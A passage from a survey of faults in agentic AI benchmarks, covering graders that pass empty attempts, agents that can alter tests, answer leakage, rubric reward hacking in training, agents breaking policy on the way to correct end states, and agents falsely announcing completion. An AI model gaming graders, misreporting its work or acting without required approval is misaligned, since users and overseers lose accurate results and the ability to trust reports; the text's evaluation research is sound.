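Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how designers report their results. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flawed grading, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, met every item on both tasks and grading, according to the scores on the project's website (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

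An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the customer in those tasks wants something impossible, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed, and never replying also leaves it unchanged. Another 2% of the tasks require the agent's messages to contain text copied from the database, so an agent that dumped the whole database into the conversation would pass 40%.

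Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, which is a little misleading. A good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses, and it deserves its pass on the same tasks. The result means that a pass on these tasks can't distinguish such an agent from one that is switched off. (It is also unclear which condition the flaw breaches. The paper gives it as an example of a flawed task, but the published scores count it against the grading.)

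In KernelBench, agents write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The grader runs each kernel on random inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted version. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so kernels that worked for only one shape or layout passed. When Zhu and colleagues rechecked a set of kernels that another team had published, the share that was correct was 31 percentage points lower than reported.

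OSWorld sometimes failed agents that had done the task correctly, because outside websites had changed. These changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes one case, in which a travel-style search page had dropped the label that the grader used to find the date. The best open-source agent at the time scored 28 points too low on the browser section.

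Some of these flaws now have repairs:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Doing nothing passes impossible tasks | 38% for a do-nothing agent (airline) | The auditors published a patch |
| OSWorld | Changed websites break the grader | 28 points too low for one agent (browser) | The auditors published a patch |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can alter the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved | The auditors proposed a fix |
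| KernelBench | Test inputs vary too little | 31 points too high | Partial |
| WebArena | Irrelevant text and empty replies can pass | 1.4% to 5.2% too high | The auditors list no fix |
| CVE-Bench | The grader takes a logged command as proof that it ran | About 33 points too high | Fixed during the audit |

The patches and the proposed fix are in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's code repository. KernelBench's maintainers released a new version, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* makes the wider range of random values optional and describes no tests with varied shapes or layouts. The maintainers report that new exploits appear even after they patch the known ones, and are often harder to detect.

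τ-bench needed more than the patch. *SABER* (2025) reports airline tasks with contradictory booking policies and shop tasks that say to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. Sierra, the company behind *τ-bench*, drew on outside audits for τ³-bench, which it released in March 2026. The new version includes more than 75 task fixes, according to its repository, *tau2 bench*. They remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and fix impossible constraints.

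### When the tests reject good work

The most detailed evidence on false fails comes from coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark if every other task is sound.

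The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original programmer wrote but that is not in the task description. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Such tasks passed both the original filter and the vetting for the Verified set.

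In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the task didn't describe. In one case, a programmer had fixed three reported faults in a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so agents often made the requested repair but still failed the tests.

Faulty tests can also be passed through *contamination*, meaning the model saw the test material during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A stronger programmer who didn't know this would probably have failed. OpenAI's researchers also got models from three companies to reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting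 scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI audited those tasks too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own software environment, and a researcher made the final judgment. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

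There were four main types of fault. Some tests enforced details that the task didn't specify, some tasks left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and some instructions pointed toward the wrong behavior or contradicted the tests. These three mostly produce false fails. The fourth produces false passes, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose it as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review chose it in only 4.1%, so AI reviewers may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

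If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best reported score is 80.3%, so the model that achieved it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original fix. Some reviewers may also have mistaken difficult tasks for broken ones. The audit doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, but it makes an 80% pass rate hard to interpret.

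OpenAI now advises developers to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully, and calls for new benchmarks that experienced programmers build specifically to test models. This advice is sound because a programmer on an open-source project writes tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and has no reason to make them fair to someone who has read only the original request.

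Other kinds of task have similar faults. Agents failed some Terminal-Bench tasks because they saved a script somewhere other than where the tests looked for it, though the instructions hadn't specified a location. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query although the tests expected the output of a different database system. Several tasks that had seemed beyond agents' abilities, because no agent had ever solved them, then became solvable, and none remains unsolved.

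False fails can also favor the wrong agents. Some METR tasks asked agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it. Models that ignored the stated target did better on these tasks than models that followed it, according to Anthropic. Correcting such a fault could therefore change the models' ranking as well as raise their scores.

The τ²-bench booking that Claude Opus 4.5 made through a loophole in the airline's policy is more debatable. In Anthropic's view it served the customer better, but the airline presumably didn't intend the loophole, and a company testing an agent might want to know that it looks for loopholes. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether the agent's job was to get the customer the best result or to apply the policy as the airline meant it. The task didn't specify which, and the attempt scored zero, the same as one that booked the wrong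 flight.

### Right answers from the wrong source

An agent with a browser or a terminal can come across the answer while it works. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term *protocol validity* to mean that success requires the intended ability throughout the evaluation. They call a score misleading when the benchmark exposed something useful, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. They also call it misleading when the grader gave credit for an invalid submission, even if the agent did nothing to exploit the flaw. An agent that opens a file of held-out data but doesn't use it has therefore not inflated its score.

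They measure inflation as $G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the five cases with a suitable comparison were as follows:

| What the benchmark exposed | Inflation $G$ |
|---|---|
| A published solution | 0.447 (Frontier Science) |
| Test files or held-out data | No comparison available |
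| A pattern in how the tasks were generated | 0.621 (a constructed test) |
| Feedback that gradually revealed the target | 0.835 (EdgeBench) |
| A grader that credited invalid work | 0.859 (EdgeBench), 1.00 (WildClawBench) |

These are individual cases, some chosen because they were severe, and they don't represent the average error of any benchmark. In the WildClawBench case, an empty submission received full marks.

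Shao and colleagues had a model judge examine 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The problem was most common in Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494. The judge found the problem in 331 of those passes (67%), usually because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Counting only the other 163 passes lowers the success rate from 51% to 17%. The rate for independent work is probably between the two, since an agent that copied a solution might also have been able to derive it.

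The rates elsewhere were much lower, except on AutoLab, where the judge found cases in 24 of 36 transcripts. It found none in five groups of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified it found cases in 21.7% of transcripts, but the researchers had selected those transcripts because they looked suspicious. On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labeled, the judge caught 29 of 38 instances of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine derivations.

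Finding the right paper is useful work for a research assistant. The objection applies only if someone cites the score as evidence that the agent can derive scientific results by itself.

A transcript can show that an agent saw the answer, but not that it needed the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this with an experiment on *success provenance*, meaning whether a success rests on the information the task was supposed to provide. They gave models questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each question came in three versions:

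1. The model could consult only the permitted sources.
2. One source also stated the correct answer.
3. The same source stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

Across three models and 135 questions, the success rate was between 19.1 and 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. This suggests the extra statement did more than draw attention to a useful source, because if that were its only effect, the wrong answer should have helped about as much. Part of the gap comes from wrong answers misleading the models, and the comparison can't separate this from the help correct answers gave.

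In a further test, Luo and Peng split the answer across two sources, neither enough alone. Success still depended on the supplied answer, with differences of 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models. A simple detector that looked for a single source matching both the question and the model's answer did worse than chance.

With only the permitted sources, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, but the gap disappeared when both had access to the correct answer. These are small, older models and the researchers planted the answers deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often exposure occurs in practice. It does suggest that a leak could distort leaderboards even when every agent has the same access to it, because the leak helps most on tasks an agent would otherwise have failed.

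### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a rubric, the score is the weighted fraction of criteria that a model judge marks as met. Over thousands of rounds, the model can learn to do whatever raises that fraction, including exploiting the judge's mistakes.

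In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models also graded the answers, but their grades didn't affect the training.

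Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Under the weak judge, all three reference models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The typical errors were accepting half of a two-part criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. Under the strong judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

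The rubrics themselves remained a problem even with a better judge. Three reference models compared answers from before and after the model was trained with the strong judge. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

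This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. A model can earn most of the points by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't proved that this caused the decline, and they ran each training setup only once. Their reference graders are also models, and the task was to write single answers, so the size of the effect could differ for agents. Still, a rubric that ranks ordinary answers sensibly may stop doing so once a model has trained on it, so there is good reason to keep some criteria out of training.

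*RubricArmor* repairs gaps in a rubric before training begins. It also describes a method that leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the rubric changes from step to step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in training, reports that incomplete rubrics do gradual harm, while reversed criteria cut one score from 23.4 to 2.9.

### Checking the benchmark before trusting the score

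A reference solution offers limited protection against false fails. Every task in SWE-bench Verified has one that passes, the original programmer's fix, but the tests were still unfair because they fitted that fix too closely. A second solution by someone who hadn't seen the first would probably have exposed the `get_annotation` problem at once.

The easiest check for false passes is the do-nothing baseline, in which the evaluator submits an empty attempt and grades it. On the invoice rubric, an empty attempt would meet one of the ten criteria, that all other records stay unchanged, so it would score 10% under partial credit and fail under all-or-nothing grading. Evaluators can also try an agent that lists every possible answer. These baselines catch graders that give credit for no work, but a grader that accepts a plausible wrong answer will pass both checks.

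Isolation keeps the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach. The checklist recommends separating agents completely from the correct results and clearing all leftover data before each task. Clearing the data matters even if nobody has left an answer in it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Leftover files or exhausted memory can also make several attempts fail together, which looks like a consistent weakness in the agent.

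Evaluators can catch some false passes by checking whether the results are physically plausible. KernelBench's maintainers calculate the shortest time in which a given chip could do the required arithmetic. In one example, multiplying two large matrices on an Nvidia H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so a kernel timed at less than that can't have done the work.

None of these checks replaces reading transcripts. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK institute AISI, covers 6,390 transcripts from agents based on nine models, working on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily and suggested in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, but a refusal is little evidence of whether the agent could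 have done the task.

Many of those transcripts were as long as a novel, so people can't read them all. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, automate much of the review with four checks on a recorded score. They run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output, trace where the values in the answer came from, compare the agent's claim of success with the outcome, and repeat the task five times. On 108 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

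The other passes may still have been correct, because a correct result fails the test if the agent can't repeat it reliably, which was the main cause on Terminal-Bench, or if the researchers can't rerun the grader. But the researchers also found recorded passes that the benchmark's own grader scored at zero the second time, and grading errors in the other direction. Rerunning the grader on saved output requires no new attempts by the agent, so evaluators could reasonably do it before they publish a score.

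## Should a correct result count if the agent broke rules on the way?

A grader can judge the final result correctly and still pass an agent that broke a rule along the way. Suppose two customers each report an unauthorized payment to a bank, and a different agent files an identical dispute for each. The bank wants such reports confirmed in writing, and US regulations require it to tell customers this, and give them the address, when they make the report. Only one agent does this, so the other customer doesn't know the bank expects a letter. A check of the dispute records would still pass both agents.

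The example comes from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields. The same problem arises with permission, because a payment leaves the same balance whether or not anyone approved it. Agents in *Bank-World* moved money without approval.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for an attempt that reaches the correct end state through violations. To find such attempts they propose *procedure-aware evaluation*, which divides an agent's actions into three kinds. *Reading* retrieves information, and the auditor asks whether the agent had the right to see it. *Writing* changes a record, and the auditor asks whether the policy permitted the change. *Communicating* is anything the agent tells the user, and the auditor asks whether it was true. Comparing these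 actions with the policy, the tool results and each other gives four integrity checks:

| Check | What the auditor asks | A violation in a passing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the policy? | It changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Did it describe the policy correctly? | It invented a 48-hour free cancellation window |
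| Execution consistency | Did it do what it said it did? | It agreed to transfer a customer and never made the transfer |
| Data faithfulness | Did it report the data correctly? | It gave an 11 p.m. departure as 5 p.m. |

Each check gives 1 or 0. Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered the user's direct questions. If $U$ is the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result, the revised result is

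$$U' = U \times I_{\text{compliance}} \times I_{\text{policy}} \times I_{\text{execution}} \times I_{\text{data}} \times I_{\text{wishes}} \times I_{\text{questions}}.$$

A single zero in the formula voids the success, as a failed mandatory criterion does in a rubric. In one airline attempt, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost \$69. The customer agreed, but the agent charged \$209. τ-bench passed the attempt because the final booking matched the expected one, whereas the formula voids it.

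Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts per task, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts:

| Setting | Model | Success rate | After voiding | Successes voided | pass^4 | pass^4 after voiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Shop | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Shop | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
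| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

According to the judge, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. Voiding those successes also changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower one after voiding.

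### How much of the finding survives

GPT-5 judged its own transcripts and its competitors'. In the self-preference tests described earlier, it favored its own work more than any other judge did, so this bias may explain part of its lead here.

Cao and colleagues reread all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. Removing the other seven flags would lower the airline rates only slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. But the researchers didn't do the same for successes that the judge had cleared, so nobody knows how many violations it missed.

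The manual review has inconsistencies of its own. In one task, a customer asks to add insurance to an existing booking. When GPT-5 refused because insurance can't be added after booking, the reviewers called this correct. When Mistral gave the same reason on the same task, they called it an invented restriction. (Mistral's attempt would have been void anyway, since it also offered the customer a flight that it had made up.)

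Some violations came from the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for this in a GPT-5 transcript, but they describe the same ending in two Mistral transcripts as the agent's failure to act. In the GPT-5 transcript, the agent had refused every forbidden request and offered a new flight, which the policy allows. If it had been able to make the booking, it would have failed, because the grader penalized any change to the database.

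Even after these corrections, passing attempts include wrong charges and false information about flights, which a comparison of databases can miss. The percentages are less certain because they depend on which rules the evaluator enforces. Under the formula, a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies an attempt just as a tripled charge does.

Other studies show that the number of successes flagged for breaking rules depends heavily on which rules are checked. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a model to extract rules from agents' instructions and check transcripts against them. Of 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one rule. But in 449 of the 723 violations across that model's transcripts, the agent had written to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the instructions prohibit but few customers would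 notice. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used coded rules that apply only to the agent's actions. On the same benchmark's airline tasks, these rules flagged 10 of 189 successes in one set of attempts and 17 of 98 from another model.

In *CXBench*, 69% of 840 attempts reached the right outcome, but only 14% also passed the process checks. An expert agreed with the judge's process verdict on 88% of 120 transcripts, although the researchers had used those transcripts to tune the judge. In the standard version, the software submits forms after the customer confirms. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit them itself. With every check in force, 0.8% of these attempts passed both outcome and process. After the researchers dropped the checks on how submission works, 18.3% of the same transcripts passed. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list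 of rules that were checked.

### Announcing a success that didn't happen

A different failure is *false success*, in which the agent says it has finished a task that it hasn't. An end-state check catches this because the expected record is missing, but the customer has no such check and may believe that a refund is on its way.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in 9,876 τ²-bench transcripts, 1,730 of which were failures. The agent claimed completion in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the shop failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. Telecom customers have tools and can see whether their phone works, which might discourage false claims. Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis because only one setting works this way. The rate of false claims also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

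A failure counted as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on phrasing. Only two kinds of agent ever recorded a failure, and of their 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, 75.8% were recorded as successes.

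Advani then tested whether a monitor could spot false successes without access to the correct end state. Monitors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a random false success is rated more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best of five judge models reached 0.64 on τ²-bench, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Reviewing only the 10% of transcripts rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge.

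The classifier is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but half of its flags at that setting were false alarms. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline transcripts and tested it on shop transcripts, or vice versa. The classifier relies on how false successes tend to be worded and doesn't check whether a refund exists. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

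The AppWorld comparison, in which the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, is weaker evidence than it looks. All the attempts had failed, and the classifier and judges had to separate those that claimed success from those that admitted failure. A monitor could do this by reading the status field. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed its task, would have scored 0.5 because it would have answered "no" every time.

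### The case for grading only the result

Grading every step can fail an agent for being resourceful. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a measure that compares an agent's steps with a reference path and stops giving credit at the first difference, even if the agent later reaches an equivalent state. On the invoice task, an agent that opened the delivery records before the payments could lose nearly all its credit for a harmless choice. The paper's separate measure of task success allows other valid orders. Anthropic advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

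The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found shows how hard it is to anticipate every route an agent might take. The customer had a basic economy ticket, and the policy forbids flight changes on those tickets. But it allows any passenger to upgrade to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes how the agent proposed to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal.

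This argument is strongest against requiring a fixed sequence of steps and much weaker against a rule such as "get approval before you pay", because an agent that pays first hasn't found a better way to get approval. Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund conversation requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to \$100 or less.

### Checking constraints and leaving the route free

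The usual compromise is to enforce a few constraints, such as approval, privacy and no unwanted side effects, and otherwise let the agent work in any order. For example, if the steps of a job could succeed in any order, requiring approval before payment would still allow half of the possible orders, while failing every agent that pays before getting approval.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, expresses constraints as forbidden actions, forbidden values in an action, and records that must stay unchanged. Of 2,640 attempts at tasks with such constraints, 91.2% broke none, but only 66.8% met every requirement. Most failures were due to unfinished or incorrect work, a very different result from that of *CXBench*.

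An agent that does nothing breaks few rules, so evaluations have to report compliance alongside completion. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, counts an attempt as a success only if the agent meets every goal and never breaks a safety constraint. It reports safe but incomplete attempts separately.

Evaluators also need to know that a permitted route exists. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by running eight models up to four times each on 648 tasks. At least one attempt succeeded without breaking a rule on 86% of the tasks analyzed, and no attempt succeeded on another 8%. The remaining 5%, or 35 tasks, are suspect because agents completed them only by breaking a rule. Either the permitted route is very hard to find or the designers closed it by accident.

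### Where the line is hard to draw

Some instructions protect someone, while others are closer to advice. Sharma and colleagues found attempts in which the agent had to use a calculator tool but did the sum itself, for example correctly adding \$248 and \$259 to get \$507. A company might have added the rule because models sometimes get sums wrong, or because auditors need a record of each calculation. Skipping the calculator did harm here only if the rule was there for the auditors. The same question of whether breaking a rule did harm applies to each process criterion in rubrics such as SkillForgeBench's.

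Consent is harder to judge. In one τ-bench attempt, a customer asked for a refund as a travel certificate. The system rejected that, and Kimi sent \$2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking again. According to the task's instructions, the customer would have accepted a refund to the original payment method, which was the gift card. The result was acceptable to this customer only by luck, since the agent could not have known that without asking.

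Evaluators also disagree about whether an attempted violation should count if the software blocks it. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) logs blocked attempts but voids a success only if the forbidden action took effect. That suits a buyer whose own software would block the same actions, but someone deploying the agent without those safeguards would want the attempts counted.

The loophole case depends on whether a rule covers only what it literally forbids. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the model, Anthropic's announcement called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the system card as saying that the behavior disappeared once the policy stated that no route to a flight change was acceptable. This suggests that the original wording was at least part of the problem. Cao and colleagues' review even faults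 Kimi for telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and not mentioning the upgrade exception. An agent could therefore fail the benchmark for using an exception that it may have to mention to pass the review.

A reasonable policy is to void a success when the broken rule protects money, privacy, safety or someone's right to decide, and to report other violations separately. The coded rules need testing first because they can be wrong. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, Yu's rules flagged 71 of 570 successes. In 26 of those, the user had asked for the forbidden action. Yu recommends running the rules over existing transcripts to see whether they reject anything a user requested.

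## Do high scores mean the work is good enough to use?

A benchmark's designers decide what counts as a pass, but the person who receives the work may have a different standard. One way to compare the two standards is to ask that person whether they would use the work the benchmark scored. METR did this in March 2026 with code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests determine the score.

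### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the official version. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

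Maintainers also turn down work by people, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. To correct for this, METR divided the agents' merge rates by the human one:

$$\text{corrected merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of the agent's changes that maintainers would merge}}{0.68}.$$

If an agent passes the tests on 60% of issues and the maintainers would merge its changes on 24%, the corrected merge rate is 0.24 / 0.68, or about 35%. The correction shrinks the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate from 36 points to 25. In METR's results, the average gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

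The correction is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected merge rate in the example above could be anywhere from 30% to 44%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human changes, which would make the 68% too high.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' objections to final details can't explain most of the gap.

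The maintainers gave three main reasons for turning down changes that had passed the tests:

- **Code quality.** The change was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** It solved the reported issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality.** It had bugs or didn't solve the issue.

The second and third are false passes in the ordinary sense, because the software doesn't work as it should. Code quality is a separate requirement that the tests didn't measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many failures shifted from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker in this area than Anthropic's models.

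METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Many of the failures METR reviewed came from weaker models and were probably genuine.

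METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. But METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

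### Most of the steps, the wrong conclusion

A high rubric score is also weak evidence that the final result is right. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents raw data from single-cell biology, which measures the activity of genes in individual cells. In each of its 21 tasks, which are based on published studies, the agent has to reach a scientific conclusion without being told which methods to use. The agent answers in a fixed vocabulary, and a program checks the answer. Four model judges separately score the transcript against a rubric of the analysis's critical steps.

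In one task, the agent has to use data from monkey embryos containing human cells to decide whether one family of molecular signals dominates communication between the human and monkey cells. The data showed many signals in both directions and no dominant family, but many agents named the family with the largest raw count. Only 2 of 50 attempts passed. An agent can therefore identify the cells, match genes between the species and find plausible signals, and still report a false conclusion.

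Only 125 of 1,068 attempts (11.7%) passed, but 1,066 earned some rubric credit. Passing attempts averaged 75.9% on the rubric, and failing ones averaged 58.7%. A randomly chosen passing attempt has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time.

Selecting attempts by rubric score would help, but someone would still need to check the results. Of the 106 attempts in the highest-scoring tenth, 47 (44%) had the right answer. Noisy grading probably isn't the main reason for the weak link between score and correctness, since the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.90 on average. The rubric mostly measures whether the agent did the intermediate work, and an agent can do that work and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

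The outcome check isn't perfect either. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject valid conclusions its designers didn't anticipate, so some of the failing attempts may have been scientifically defensible. They still use it for the official score and keep the rubric as a diagnostic tool.

Office work shows a similar pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that their research institute, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

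In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The models completed no task acceptably, partly because of how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are ones models can't yet do. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

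### Comparing agents with professionals

A benchmark's designers can ask experts whether an agent's work is better than a professional's, instead of writing criteria. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method for 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its 1,320 tasks require ordinary work products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two files, and ranks the files without knowing which one the model made. The model gets a win, a tie or a loss.

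Scores on this measure have risen quickly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons. In a later update, the best model won or tied about 74%.

An expert comparing two files can consider qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But a win only means that the expert preferred the model's file to one person's. One file still wins when both contain a serious error. A model could also lose every comparison even though a client would have paid for its work. And a win rate of 75% doesn't show whether the model's losing files were slightly worse or disastrous.

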